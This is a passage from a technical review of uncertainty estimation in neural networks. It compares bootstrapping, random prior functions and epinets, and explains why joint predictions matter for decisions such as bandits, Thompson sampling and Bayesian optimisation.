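| Exact posterior | 0.0099 | 0.50 |
| Random priors only, best scale | 0.0050 | 12.9 |
| Random priors and target noise | 0.0099 | 0.50 |

With random priors alone, the ensemble is overconfident in the first direction. In the second, its variance is 12.9, although the prior variance was 1.

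The theorem assumes infinitely many members whose average equals the posterior mean, so an ensemble with a somewhat biased average might do better. The loss of 1.29 nats is also measured between whole distributions over the weights. Dwaracherla and colleagues argue informally that the joint KL loss approaches this value as the number of labels predicted together grows, so the loss for ten labels may be lower.

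The ratios also differ under constant noise if the inputs vary a lot in one direction and little in another, as they often do in real datasets.

Random priors alone work in two cases. In the first, the noise is constant, the inputs vary equally in all directions, and the prior scale grows with the dataset. In the second, the labels have almost no noise. Each member then fits the data exactly and keeps its random prior value in every direction that the data do not constrain, as a sample from the posterior would. A large network trained on clearly labelled images resembles the second case, because it has far more weights than examples and its labels are almost noiseless.

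No exact result of this kind exists for neural networks, but Milios, Michiardi and Filippone (2020) provide partial support in *A Variational View on Bootstrap Ensembles as Bayesian Inference*. They perturb both the data and the prior for each ensemble member, and derive conditions under which every training step brings the ensemble's distribution closer to the posterior.

### The ingredients separated on the Neural Testbed

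The original testbed does not isolate the effect of bootstrapping, because Osband and colleagues tuned bootstrapping as a hyperparameter, choosing between Bernoulli weights, exponential weights and none. They attribute ensemble+'s advantage to its prior functions. In an example with two input dimensions, the plain ensemble and ensemble+ had similar average predictions, but the boundary between classes differed clearly across the members of ensemble+ and was almost the same across those of the plain ensemble.

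This fits the earlier finding that prior functions helped most with 30 or fewer training examples. So few examples leave much of a two-dimensional input space without data, and the prior functions make the ensemble members' predictions differ there.

To separate the effects of prior functions and bootstrapping, Dwaracherla and colleagues compared ensembles of 100 networks with neither, with prior functions alone, and with both. The bootstrapped networks used a keep rate of 0.5. Most of the results appear only in graphs, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size. On problems with 100 input dimensions, none of the ensembles predicted single labels significantly better than one network. The joint scores, which used dyadic batches of ten labels, depended on how the team tuned the ensembles.

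With the best settings for each problem, the plain ensemble was somewhat better than a single network, and prior functions improved it greatly, but bootstrapping added nothing. When one setting was used for every problem, the bootstrapped ensemble was the best. The likely explanation, based on linear regression, is that the right prior scale depends on the amount of data if the prior functions have to produce all the disagreement between networks, while bootstrapping adjusts to the amount of data without retuning. These training sets ranged from 100 to 100,000 examples.

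The prior scale doesn't need to be exact. In 100 dimensions with little label noise, performance changed only moderately as long as the scale was roughly right. Removing the prior functions did more harm. With few training examples, the ensemble without them scored close to a predictor that always gives both classes a probability of 50%.

The team then made some labels noisier than others by changing a quarter of the 1s in the training data to 0s. They averaged the results over 100 random seeds and tuned both kinds of ensemble for each setting. All the ensembles still made similar marginal predictions. Prior functions again greatly improved joint predictions, and this time bootstrapping improved them further, by a statistically significant amount. In ten dimensions, most of the gain from bootstrapping came at intermediate training set sizes. The prior matters more than the noise when there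 are very few examples, and the posterior is already narrow when there are very many.

These flips all go in one direction and the test labels appear to be unchanged, so the flips bias the training data as well as varying the noise. Where label 1 is almost certain, it appears in the training data only 75% of the time. Bootstrapping may therefore have helped partly by making the ensemble rely less on misleading data. Symmetric noise in both the training and test labels would test the theory more cleanly.

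### Photographs with clean and corrupted labels

On CIFAR-10, Dwaracherla and colleagues used convolutional networks with 11 blocks. Each prior function was a much smaller convolutional network with random weights. They trained the models on 10, 100, 1,000 and all 50,000 images and averaged the results over the four training set sizes.

With 100 members, the plain ensemble and the ensemble with prior functions made similar marginal predictions, slightly better than a single network's. The plain ensemble also had a better joint score than the single network, and adding prior functions improved that score much further. Prior functions helped most when there were few training images.

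Dwaracherla and colleagues tested bootstrapping with ten-member ensembles, choosing the best prior scale for each training set size. Prior functions still improved joint predictions, though less than with 100 members. Bootstrapping with keep rates of 0.75 and 0.9 did not help further, and a keep rate of 0.5 made both marginal and joint predictions worse. At that rate, each network trains on only about 25,000 of the 50,000 images. They suspect that the small ensemble and the clean labels also contributed.

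The results were different when they gave a quarter of the images in five of the ten classes random labels from the other five. With all 50,000 images and ten members, prior functions barely improved on the plain ensemble, even with the best scale. Bootstrapping with keep rates of 0.75 and 0.9 clearly improved joint predictions, and a rate of 0.9 also improved marginal predictions.

The corruption again seems to affect only the training labels, so this test has the same weakness as the one on the testbed. But it shows that prior functions can stop helping when there are plenty of data and the remaining uncertainty comes from unreliable labels. The keep rates that helped also produce less disagreement than the classic bootstrap would. The experiment therefore shows that a moderate amount of uncertainty from bootstrapping improves the score, not that bootstrapping gives the right amount. In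 this experiment, the team did not try exponential weights, which would have kept every image and produced the full spread.

### A decision problem with unequal noise

Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested bootstrapping and random prior functions on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and observes a noisy reward. The bandit had four actions, each with two features. The expected reward was a linear function of the features, and the noise variance differed between actions. At each step, the agent drew one model at random from its ensemble and took the action for which that model predicted the highest reward. They measured regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action.

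The agent with a plain ensemble had by far the highest regret. Adding prior functions reduced regret greatly, and bootstrapping reduced it further. The team computed the result for infinitely many members to remove the effect of ensemble size.

The comparison favours bootstrapping in one respect, because the bootstrapped ensemble used the settings that reproduce the exact posterior, which requires knowing the noise variance of every action. The other ensembles weighted all observations equally. The team therefore added an ensemble that had prior functions and weighted each observation according to its noise. This reduced regret somewhat, but the bootstrapped ensemble was still the best, so knowledge of the noise explains only part of its advantage.

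### The case against bootstrapping

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had poor results with resampling, and the usual explanation is that each network gets fewer distinct examples. A network trained on only 63% of the data is less accurate, and averaging may not make up for that.

Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) tested this explanation in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?* Even after they adjusted for the share of distinct examples, bootstrapped ensembles were no better than simpler ones. The loss of examples may explain why bootstrapping hurts, but not why it fails to help after this adjustment. Nixon and colleagues questioned whether randomising the data had any value.

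In *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022) cite a simpler form of this result. They write that Nixon and colleagues attributed the decline to having fewer distinct examples, but omit the finding that adjusting for this brought no benefit. Sluijterman and colleagues argue for bootstrapping because all members of a plain ensemble see the same examples, so the ensemble captures the randomness of training but not of the data. They used a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new targets from a fitted model instead of leaving examples out. In regression, it improved confidence intervals without reducing accuracy.

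Dwaracherla and colleagues reply that Nixon and colleagues used small ensembles, tested problems with little label noise and scored only marginal predictions. The results from Dwaracherla and colleagues best support the point about label noise. When they used ten-member ensembles on photographs with little label noise, bootstrapping didn't help joint predictions either, so scoring joint predictions isn't enough to reverse the finding.

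Another experiment compared ensembles of different sizes on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the labels randomised. Bootstrapping sometimes hurt the marginal predictions of small ensembles but improved those of larger ones, and it clearly improved joint predictions. However, this experiment fixed the prior scale at 3, while the 100-member test on clean labels had used 30. If 3 was too small, bootstrapping may have added disagreement between ensemble members that a larger prior scale would have provided anyway.

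Jain and Bates measured how much disagreement comes from the data and how much from the training process. They made ten reweighted versions of each dataset and trained ten networks with different random seeds on each (four versions and four seeds for ImageNet). They then divided the epistemic uncertainty about each test input into a part due to reweighting and a part due to the seeds:

| Dataset | Reweighting part as a fraction of the seed part |
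|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.21 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.50 |
| Skin lesion images | 0.55 |
| News articles | 0.42 |

These fractions are probably too high. An average over ten seeds still contains about a tenth of the variation between seeds, and the method counts this remainder as an effect of reweighting. When predictions differ only slightly, this adds about 0.1 to the fraction, or 0.25 with four seeds. The true figure for ImageNet may therefore be closer to 0.25.

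Random seeds therefore account for most of the disagreement in these networks, which helps explain why bootstrapping adds so little on standard benchmarks. But the total disagreement may still be too small. In the testbed, different starting weights produced too little disagreement to improve joint predictions much. Jain and Bates also looked at one input at a time, so their results don't show whether seeds and reweighting produce the right dependence between inputs.

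### Bootstrapping where there are no data

A more basic limitation is that bootstrapping can only vary the existing data. If every label so far is zero, every reweighted dataset also has only zero labels, and the ensemble members may all learn to predict zero everywhere.

Osband and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 with a game on an $N \times N$ grid. The player must make $N$ correct moves in a row to earn a reward, and each correct move carries a small penalty. A player moving at random needs about $2^N$ attempts to find the reward, or about a million for $N=20$. The team compared three bootstrapped ensembles of 20 networks on grids up to $60 \times 60$. One had no prior, one penalised distance from the random starting weights, and one had prior functions.

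All three methods did better than random exploration, but only the ensemble with prior functions solved the large grids. Its learning time grew roughly as $N^3$. Penalising distance from random weights had little effect, although in a linear model it is equivalent to adding a prior function. Osband and colleagues suggest that such a penalty only weakly controls the outputs of a large network. A prior function acts on the output directly, and it lets the initial weights serve only as the starting point for training.

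Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, independently confirmed this limitation. On the grid with $N=20$, an agent that only reweighted its past experience failed in all ten runs. Vashishtha's method adds invented experience, drawn at random from the whole space of situations, and trains a single network on the weighted mixture. It succeeded in all ten runs and settled on the best strategy after about 600 attempts, compared with about 5,200 for a bootstrapped ensemble with prior functions.

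The invented rewards were spread evenly between 0 and 1, while almost all real rewards in this game are zero or slightly negative. This makes unexplored squares look attractive, which is what the game requires, so the faster learning is not evidence that the method approximates the posterior better.

Vashishtha also compared uncertainty directly, using a regression problem whose training inputs form a ring with an empty centre. Each method produced ten networks, and the table gives their disagreement in nats:

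| Method | In the empty centre | On the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Invented examples | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Bootstrapping with prior functions | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| MC dropout | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Members of the ensemble with prior functions disagreed almost twice as much in the centre as members of the plain ensemble. They also disagreed more on the ring, so the contrast between the two regions was slightly lower. Without the exact posterior, we can't tell which figure for the centre is best. The invented examples had random targets with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a different value would have changed the result in the first row.

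### Diversity of the wrong kind

Ensemble members can disagree by the right amount at every input and still give a bad joint prediction. The online note *Evaluating model ensembles* illustrates this with a regression ensemble and two test inputs. At each input, the members' narrow predictions combine into a suitably wide one. But members that predict a high value at one input predict a low value at the other, so the ensemble implies a negative correlation that the labels may not have.

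A numerical version has two members. The first predicts 1 at the first input and −1 at the second, while the other member predicts the reverse. Each treats the label as normally distributed around its prediction with a standard deviation of 0.5. For comparison, a single network predicts 0 at both inputs with the same standard deviation. If the labels turn out to be 1 and 1, the log losses are:

| | Loss on each label | Joint loss |
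|---|---|---|
| Single network | 2.23 | 4.45 |
| Ensemble | 0.92 | 8.45 |

The ensemble has a much lower loss than the single network on each label, but a much higher joint loss on the pair. If the labels were 1 and −1, its joint loss would be only 1.14. If all four combinations of 1 and −1 are equally likely, its average joint loss is 4.80, higher than the single network's 4.45.

This can happen in practice if one trains an ensemble to make good marginal predictions and rewards disagreement to improve them. The reward applies to each input separately, so it doesn't constrain how predictions for different inputs vary together.

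Prior functions impose a pattern on predictions where there are no data. A smooth prior network makes predictions for similar inputs rise and fall together, which is right if the true function is smooth. An unsuitable architecture can impose the wrong dependence, and tuning the prior scale can't correct that. For images, a small convolutional network is a more natural choice than a fully connected one because it responds to local patterns. However, Dwaracherla and colleagues did not compare architectures for the prior.

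### When to bootstrap

For joint predictions, a sensible starting point is an ensemble with prior functions whose scale is tuned on a joint score. Bootstrapping is also worth testing if label noise varies between inputs, if some features are measured much better than others, or if the same prior scale must be used for many datasets or for one that grows. The evidence suggests leaving bootstrapping out when the labels are clean, the ensemble has about ten members and the prior scale is well tuned. The same applies when only marginal predictions matter, unless corrupted labels are a known problem.

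The evidence for this rule comes mainly from Dwaracherla and colleagues, members of the DeepMind team that developed the testbed. Newer studies by Jain and Bates and by Vashishtha are consistent with the rule, but neither scored joint predictions.

In regression with a reliable noise estimate, adding noise of that size to the targets follows the theory most closely. For classification, exponential weights are a sensible first choice because they keep every example and produce the full bootstrap spread, although the CIFAR-10 experiments tested only Bernoulli weights. With Bernoulli weights and a small ensemble, a keep rate of 0.75 or 0.9 is safer than 0.5. In either case, the baseline ensemble without bootstrapping should have its own tuned prior scale, because a poorly chosen one can make bootstrapping look more useful than it is.

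## When joint predictions change a decision

Many decisions need only marginal predictions. A decision may need joint predictions if its reward depends on several labels together or if later choices can use the outcomes of earlier ones. Otherwise, good probabilities for single labels are enough.

### Decisions that need only marginal predictions

Suppose treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of 1 and failing to treat an ill one incurs a loss of 9. Treatment is better whenever the patient's probability of illness exceeds 0.1, regardless of the predictions for other patients. The same rule works for a thousand patients if their losses add up, because the expected total loss is the sum of the expected losses even when the losses depend on one another.

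The rule fails when the reward depends on the total in a more complicated way. Suppose a ward has ten beds, and each of 50 patients has a 10% chance of needing one. The expected number of beds needed is five, whether or not the patients' outcomes are independent. If they are independent, the chance of running out is about 1%. But the 10% may reflect doubt about whether a new strain is severe, so that either everyone will need a bed or nobody will. The chance of running out is then 10%, and the hospital needs the joint prediction to tell the two cases apart.

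### Choosing two films

Wen and colleagues give an example in which the marginal predictions lead to the wrong choice. A website recommends two of four films to a new user, who is equally likely to be either of two types. The table gives the probability that each type likes each film:

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type of user | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
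| Second type of user | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

C and D are the best two films when ranked by their separate probabilities. But whichever type the user is, the chance of liking neither is 0.27 × 0.50, or about 13%. With A and B, this chance is below 0.01%, because each type almost certainly likes one of them.

| Recommended pair | Expected number of films liked | Chance of liking at least one, if the labels were independent | Actual chance of liking at least one |
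|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 | 75% | over 99.99% |
| C and D | 1.23 | 85% | 87% |

Multiplying the marginal probabilities therefore favours the wrong pair, C and D, if the aim is for the user to like at least one film. C and D are the better choice for maximising the expected number of films the user likes, and the marginals are sufficient for that goal.

### A limit on the lost reward

Wen and colleagues also proved that good joint predictions guarantee good decisions. Suppose the reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the chosen action and on $\tau$ labels. If one chooses the action that looks best under a method's joint prediction, then

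$$\text{expected lost reward}\le\sqrt{2\,\mathbf d_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\tau}}$$

Here the KL loss is measured against the exact posterior, not the true environment. The lost reward is how far the chosen action's reward falls short of the best action's under that posterior.

To see why, let $V(a)$ be the expected reward of action $a$ under the posterior and $\hat V(a)$ its expected reward under the method's prediction. Let $a^*$ and $\hat a$ be the actions that maximise them. The lost reward is

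$$V(a^*)-V(\hat a)=\big[V(a^*)-\hat V(a^*)\big]+\big[\hat V(a^*)-\hat V(\hat a)\big]+\big[\hat V(\hat a)-V(\hat a)\big]$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat a$ maximises $\hat V$. Each of the others is at most the total variation between the two joint predictions, since rewards lie between 0 and 1. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the total variation to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, and twice this is $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Averaging over datasets and test batches preserves the bound, because the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average. (The published proof leaves out the last bracket but allows twice as much as necessary for the first, so it arrives at the same constant.)

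A joint KL loss of 0.02 limits the lost reward to at most 0.2. At a KL loss of 0.5 the limit is 1, which is no help because no decision can lose more than 1. Guaranteeing a lost reward of at most 0.01 requires a KL loss of 0.00005 or less.

Few methods come close to such values. In the Neural Testbed, the single network's tenth-order loss was 0.420 above that of SGMCMC. The exact posterior should do at least as well as SGMCMC, so apart from sampling error, the single network's loss exceeds the posterior's by at least 0.420, and the bound is at least 0.92. For ensemble+, the gap to SGMCMC was 0.068, which gives a bound of at least 0.37.

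Actual losses can be much smaller than the bound. In the film example, treating the labels as independent gives a joint KL loss of at least ln 2 (0.69), which makes the bound vacuous, but choosing C and D loses only 0.13. The guarantee also applies only to inputs like those used to measure the KL loss. For example, a good average score on random photographs is little evidence of how well the model will support a decision that involves ten similar ones.

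With $\tau=1$, the same theorem shows that a small marginal KL loss is enough for any decision that depends on a single label.

### Perfect marginals and random decisions

A small marginal loss does not guarantee good decisions when the reward depends on several labels. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues proved that a model can make perfect marginal predictions and still lead to decisions no better than guessing. Their proof is in effect about hedging bets on a coin that always lands on the same, unknown side.

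The player bets on each of $\tau$ tosses in advance, where $\tau$ is even. Write $a_t=1$ for a bet on heads and $a_t=-1$ for a bet on tails, and let $y_t$ be 1 or −1 for the result. A correct bet wins one unit and a wrong one loses it, and the reward is

$$r=1-\left(\frac1\tau\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}a_ty_t\right)^2$$

The reward is therefore highest when wins and losses cancel out. Because the coin lands the same way every time, betting on heads for half the tosses and tails for the rest always earns the full reward of 1.

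A model that treats the tosses as independent gives the right probability, 0.5, for each toss. But under this model every possible set of bets has the same expected reward, $1-1/\tau$, so the choice between them is random. A random choice does earn $1-1/\tau$ on average. That loses half of the available reward with two tosses but only a tenth with ten, so doing no better than guessing is a serious failure only when guessing loses much of the reward.

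### Choices that use earlier outcomes

In a bandit, an agent chooses actions repeatedly, and each choice also provides information for later ones, even if each reward depends on only one label. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with a bandit in which every action but one gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The remaining action either always gives 1 or always gives 0, and the agent considers the two equally likely.

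The best strategy is to try the uncertain action first, keep choosing it if it gives a reward, and otherwise switch to any other action. The expected regret, or total lost reward, of this strategy is 0.25. But the marginal prediction for every action is 0.5, so an agent that uses only marginals must choose at random until it tries the uncertain action. With 1,000 actions and a long enough run, that agent's expected regret is 250.

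Jointly predicting two rewards of the same action is enough to identify the uncertain action, because its two rewards always match. Mittal and colleagues tested their sequence-predicting transformers on bandits and active learning. In both, decisions based on simulated sequences of outcomes were consistently better than those based on the next outcome alone. This support for joint prediction is independent of DeepMind, but it comes from controlled synthetic problems.

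Joint predictions can also matter when an agent only predicts and is scored on one label at a time. Suppose the agent updates its parameters after each label and cannot store all the data. Wen and colleagues proved that if its total marginal KL loss from some point on is at most $\varepsilon$, its parameters at that point must retain all but $\varepsilon$ nats of the past data's information about the future labels jointly.

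For example, suppose that a coin's probability of heads is at first equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. After one head and one tail, the predicted probability of heads is 0.5, and another head should raise it to 0.6. After 100 heads and 100 tails, the prediction is again 0.5, but another head should raise it only to about 0.502. An agent that remembers only the current prediction cannot make both updates correctly.

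### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a simple way to balance learning about actions with choosing those that already look good. With an approximate Bayesian neural network, each step works as follows:

1. Draw one network from the method's distribution, for example one ensemble member or one dropout mask.
2. Use this network to predict the reward of every action, and take the action with the highest prediction.
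3. Observe the reward, add it to the training data and update the distribution.

The agent thus chooses each action with the probability that the method assigns to it being the best. In the bandit with one uncertain action, exact Thompson sampling tries that action with probability ½ at each step until it learns whether that action is best. Its expected regret is 0.5, however many other actions there are.

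If there is only one network, or all the sampled networks agree, Thompson sampling always takes the action that currently looks best and may never discover a better one. As with other joint predictions, drawing a new dropout mask for each input would be a mistake, because it would favour whichever action's mask happened to raise its predicted reward.

Wen and colleagues proved a regret bound for a variant of Thompson sampling that uses simulated outcomes. The agent simulates $\tau$ rewards for every action from its joint prediction, treats them as data, and draws the actions' reward probabilities from the resulting posterior. For $K$ actions with rewards of 0 or 1, if the joint KL loss is at most $\varepsilon$ at every step, the regret over $T$ steps satisfies

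$$\text{Regret}(T)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12KT\ln K}+\left(\frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}}+\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\right)T$$

The first term is the known bound for exact Thompson sampling and becomes small relative to $T$ in a long run. The term with $\tau$ is the regret added by simulating only a limited number of outcomes, and the term with $\varepsilon$ is the regret added by inaccurate joint predictions.

With ten actions and ten simulated rewards for each, the term with $\tau$ is 2.2 per step, which is more than the maximum possible regret of 1 per step. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take 5,000 simulated rewards for each action. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect better decisions from better joint predictions, but it doesn't show that a tenth-order score should predict regret in practice.

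Later theory links regret to prediction loss, which is easier to measure. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) studies Thompson sampling with a sequence model that fills in the outcomes the agent hasn't observed. It proves that regret is at most the regret in an environment that matches the model, plus a penalty for the model's excess prediction loss on data collected beforehand. Because the model predicts each outcome from the earlier ones, its total log loss over a sequence is a joint log loss. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) proves a similar bound for agents that see information about each case before choosing. That bound holds even if the model's predictions depend on the order of the outcomes.

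### The neural bandit

Osband and colleagues tested whether scores on the Neural Testbed predict success in a bandit problem. They drew 1,000 actions from a 50-dimensional normal distribution. A random network of the kind used in the testbed determined each action's probability of giving a reward of 1 rather than 0. Each agent used Thompson sampling for 50,000 steps, and the team averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

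The comparison included a single network, a deep ensemble, MC dropout, Bayes by Backprop, a hypermodel and ensemble+, all with settings chosen on the testbed. It excluded SGMCMC, the best method on the testbed, because updating it throughout the run would have taken several orders of magnitude too much computation. All the agents improved over time, but their regret differed greatly.

When the testbed and bandit experiments were repeated with ten random initialisations, total regret correlated strongly with tenth-order loss but not significantly with first-order loss. The same was true of smaller bandits with 2 and 10 dimensions. The testbed losses came from two-dimensional problems, so a test that takes little compute had some power to predict performance on much larger problems.

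*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* repeated the experiment in 100 dimensions with 30 seeds, using the epinet in place of Bayes by Backprop. Regret had a correlation of −0.01 with marginal loss (90% interval −0.23 to 0.21) and 0.73 with joint loss (0.65 to 0.81). The epinet had the lowest regret.

The study also used bsuite, a collection of small reinforcement-learning tasks that test separate skills. Methods with better joint predictions on the testbed again performed better overall, while the quality of marginal predictions was not strongly related to performance. Better joint predictions helped mainly on tasks that required exploration, where the agent had to seek out information. Ensemble+ did far better than a plain ensemble on these tasks, but the two performed similarly on most of the suite. Only ensemble+ and the epinet consistently solved large versions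 of the hardest exploration task.

### What a correlation across six methods can show

These correlations include each of the six methods many times, once per random seed. Extra seeds make the estimate for each method more precise, but they don't add methods. If the intervals treat every seed as an independent observation, they are too narrow for conclusions about methods in general.

On the testbed, two of the six methods in the first bandit study, ensemble+ and the hypermodel, had much better joint predictions than the rest. If joint predictions were unrelated to regret, the same two methods would still have the lowest regret by chance one time in 15. Their prior functions could also explain both their better joint predictions and their low regret, because these functions match or resemble the process that generates the testbed data, and the bandit's rewards come from the same kind of process.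 The bsuite results reduce this concern because those tasks are hand-designed.

The lack of correlation between marginal loss and regret is only weak evidence that marginal predictions don't matter. All six methods had marginal losses between 0.128 and 0.130, so there was almost no variation that could have affected regret. An agent with much worse marginal predictions would probably make worse decisions.

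Changing one part of a method and leaving the rest alone gives more direct evidence of cause than the correlations do. In the bandit with unequal noise described earlier, adding prior functions to an ensemble greatly reduced regret. In bsuite, ensemble+ also did better than the plain ensemble on exploration tasks. These comparisons support a causal role for prior functions, although the functions could help for reasons other than better joint predictions.

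### Evidence from Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation searches for the input that gives the highest value of an unknown function, such as the most effective recipe for a material, when each evaluation takes a lot of time or money. A surrogate model predicts the function's values, and a rule based on those predictions determines which input to evaluate next. A common rule is to choose the input with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which its value would exceed the best so far, counting shortfalls as zero.

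For one new input, expected improvement depends on the distribution of the function's value only at that input. If one chooses five inputs to evaluate at once, only the best of the five values counts, so the choice depends on the joint distribution of those values.

Comparisons across methods can be misleading. In *On the role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*, Foldager, Hansen and Jordahn (2023) found that worse calibration went with higher regret across all their models, but the association disappeared once they controlled for model type. Recalibrating the models generally didn't reduce regret either. They studied calibration rather than joint log loss, so their findings don't contradict the neural bandit result, but nobody has reported the same check for joint log loss in the bandit.

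*A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (Li, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) compared several surrogates on synthetic functions and six real-world problems. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo generally did best among the methods that treat all the weights of a finite network as random. Deep ensembles often settled on noticeably worse solutions, but improved greatly when given many evaluations. This agrees with the testbed's finding that plain ensembles represent uncertainty badly when data are scarce.

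Other results agree less well with those from the testbed. A small-batch sampler with momentum, closely related to the SGMCMC method that ranked first on the testbed, was unreliable. The ranking also varied greatly between problems, and the best surrogate on high-dimensional problems was the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network.

Li and colleagues also built hybrids that combined the average prediction of one surrogate with the uncertainty of another. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo often had better average predictions than a standard Gaussian process, but worse uncertainty estimates. A method can therefore do better at optimisation because of its average predictions, even if its uncertainty estimates are worse.

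*Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) found no clear difference between ensembles and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in a small experiment on four synthetic functions, with five inputs chosen at a time and ten repeats of each run. The paper describes this as consistent with the results of Li and colleagues, although they found ensembles clearly worse. The Monte Carlo sampler ran for only 50 warm-up steps and kept 50 samples, so it may not have come close to the posterior.

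Kristiadi and colleagues attribute linearised Laplace's success in optimisation mainly to the underlying network's accurate average predictions. The hardest of their three problems was to recover a handwritten digit by adjusting 784 pixel values. A Gaussian process did about as badly as random search, while Laplace came close to the target within a few evaluations.

The network's average predictions can also cause failures. Far from the data, a ReLU network's output keeps rising or falling in a straight line, so an unbounded search for higher predicted values can keep moving further away. Kristiadi and colleagues recommend bounding the inputs and starting the search from random points spread throughout the permitted region.

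## Joint predictions from large networks

All four standard methods require a lot of computation for large networks, because each sampled network normally needs its own pass through the whole model. Attaching a small network, called an epinet, to an ordinary one avoids most of this computation, because only the epinet has to be rerun for each sample. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks. Recent work applies the same idea to molecules and language models, but usually measures the resulting decisions instead of the joint predictions.

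### What the four methods cost

The costs are easiest to compare for a network with $W$ weights and a prediction that averages $M$ sampled networks:

| Method | Training | Stored numbers | Full passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 run | $W$ | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | $M$ runs | $MW$ | $M$ |
| MC dropout | 1 run | $W$ | $M$ |
| Bayes by Backprop | 1 run | $2W$ | $M$ |
| SGMCMC | 1 long run, or several | $MW$ | $M$ |

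A ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 50 layers, has about 25.6 million weights, so 100 copies have about 2.6 billion. One copy of a language model with 9 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes 18 gigabytes, and 100 copies take 1.8 terabytes. Training the fine-tuned language models that Heiss and colleagues combined took 3,800 GPU hours, while fitting the two calibration constants took a few CPU-minutes.

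Recent samplers that start from trained networks shorten the SGMCMC run, but they don't reduce the storage or the number of forward passes. MC dropout and Bayes by Backprop need little storage, but they still need a forward pass for every sample at prediction time. One way to reduce this computation is to put the randomness only in the last layers, so that the earlier layers run once per input and all the samples share the result.

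### How the epinet works

Osband and colleagues introduced the epinet in *Epistemic Neural Networks*. It receives features from an ordinary base network, such as the values in its last hidden layer, together with a random vector $z$ called the epistemic index. Each value of $z$ gives a different prediction function. The combined output, in logits, is

$$f(x,z)=\mu(x)+\sigma^L\big(\mathrm{sg}[\phi(x)],z\big)+\sigma^P\big(\mathrm{sg}[\phi(x)],z\big)$$

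Here $\mu(x)$ is the base network's output and $\phi(x)$ are the features. The network $\sigma^L$ is trainable, while $\sigma^P$ is a prior function with fixed random weights. "Stop gradient", written sg, means that training treats the features as constants, so the epinet's errors do not change the layers that compute them. Osband and colleagues found that networks trained this way performed well on new data more reliably.

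The trainable part has the form

$$\sigma^L(\tilde x,z)=g([\tilde x,z])^\top z$$

where $\tilde x$ stands for the features and $g$ is a small network. For an index with $D$ components and $C$ classes, $g$ produces a table of $D\times C$ numbers, and multiplying it by $z$ gives one logit per class.

To add an epinet to a trained network:

1. Freeze the base network and draw the random weights of $\sigma^P$.
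2. At each training step, take a batch of examples and draw a few values of $z$ from a standard normal distribution.
3. Average the ordinary log loss over the examples and the values of $z$, and update only $\sigma^L$.
4. To predict, run the base network once per input, draw $M$ values of $z$ and compute the epinet's output for each.

One can also train both networks together. The base network then learns through its own output $\mu(x)$, but not through the features it passes to the epinet.

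The training loss scores one label at a time. The fixed part keeps the predictions varying with $z$ on inputs away from the training examples, as prior functions do in an ensemble.

### One index for all the inputs

As with dropout masks, a joint prediction must use the same index for every input:

$$\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau)=\mathbb{E}_z\left[\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}\mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x_t,z)\big)_{y_t}\right]$$

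The softmax converts logits into probabilities. Suppose that the base network is undecided between "cat" and "dog", and that the epinet adds $a(x)\cdot z$ to the difference between the two logits, where $a(x)$ is a vector that depends on the photograph. For two photographs, the covariance of these differences is $a(x_1)\cdot a(x_2)$. With vectors of length 2, the results are:

| Vectors for the two photographs | Probability that both are cats, shared index | Separate indices |
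|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (2, 0) | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (2, 0) and (−2, 0) | 0.15 | 0.25 |

In every case, each photograph has a 50% chance of showing a cat. Sharing the index makes dependence between the labels possible, and the vectors determine its direction and strength. Sharing an index also makes dependence possible across a series of decisions. In the reinforcement-learning experiments of *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks*, the agent drew one index at the start of each episode and used it throughout.

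Osband and colleagues proved that in linear regression, an epinet's distribution converges to the exact posterior as the index $z$ gets longer. Their proof covers a version of training that gives each example a fixed random unit vector $c_i$ and shifts its target by $\sigma\,c_i\cdot z$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the label noise. Each index then corresponds to one noisy copy of the dataset, as each member does in a bootstrapped ensemble. The shifts of two examples have a correlation of $c_i\cdot c_j$, which shrinks towards zero as the index gets longer.

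With 30 components, the correlation between two shifts is typically about 0.18 in size, so the result is only approximate. Training for the ImageNet epinets also omitted these shifts and used classification instead of regression. The theorem shows the design can work in principle but doesn't guarantee good joint predictions on ImageNet.

### The ImageNet comparison

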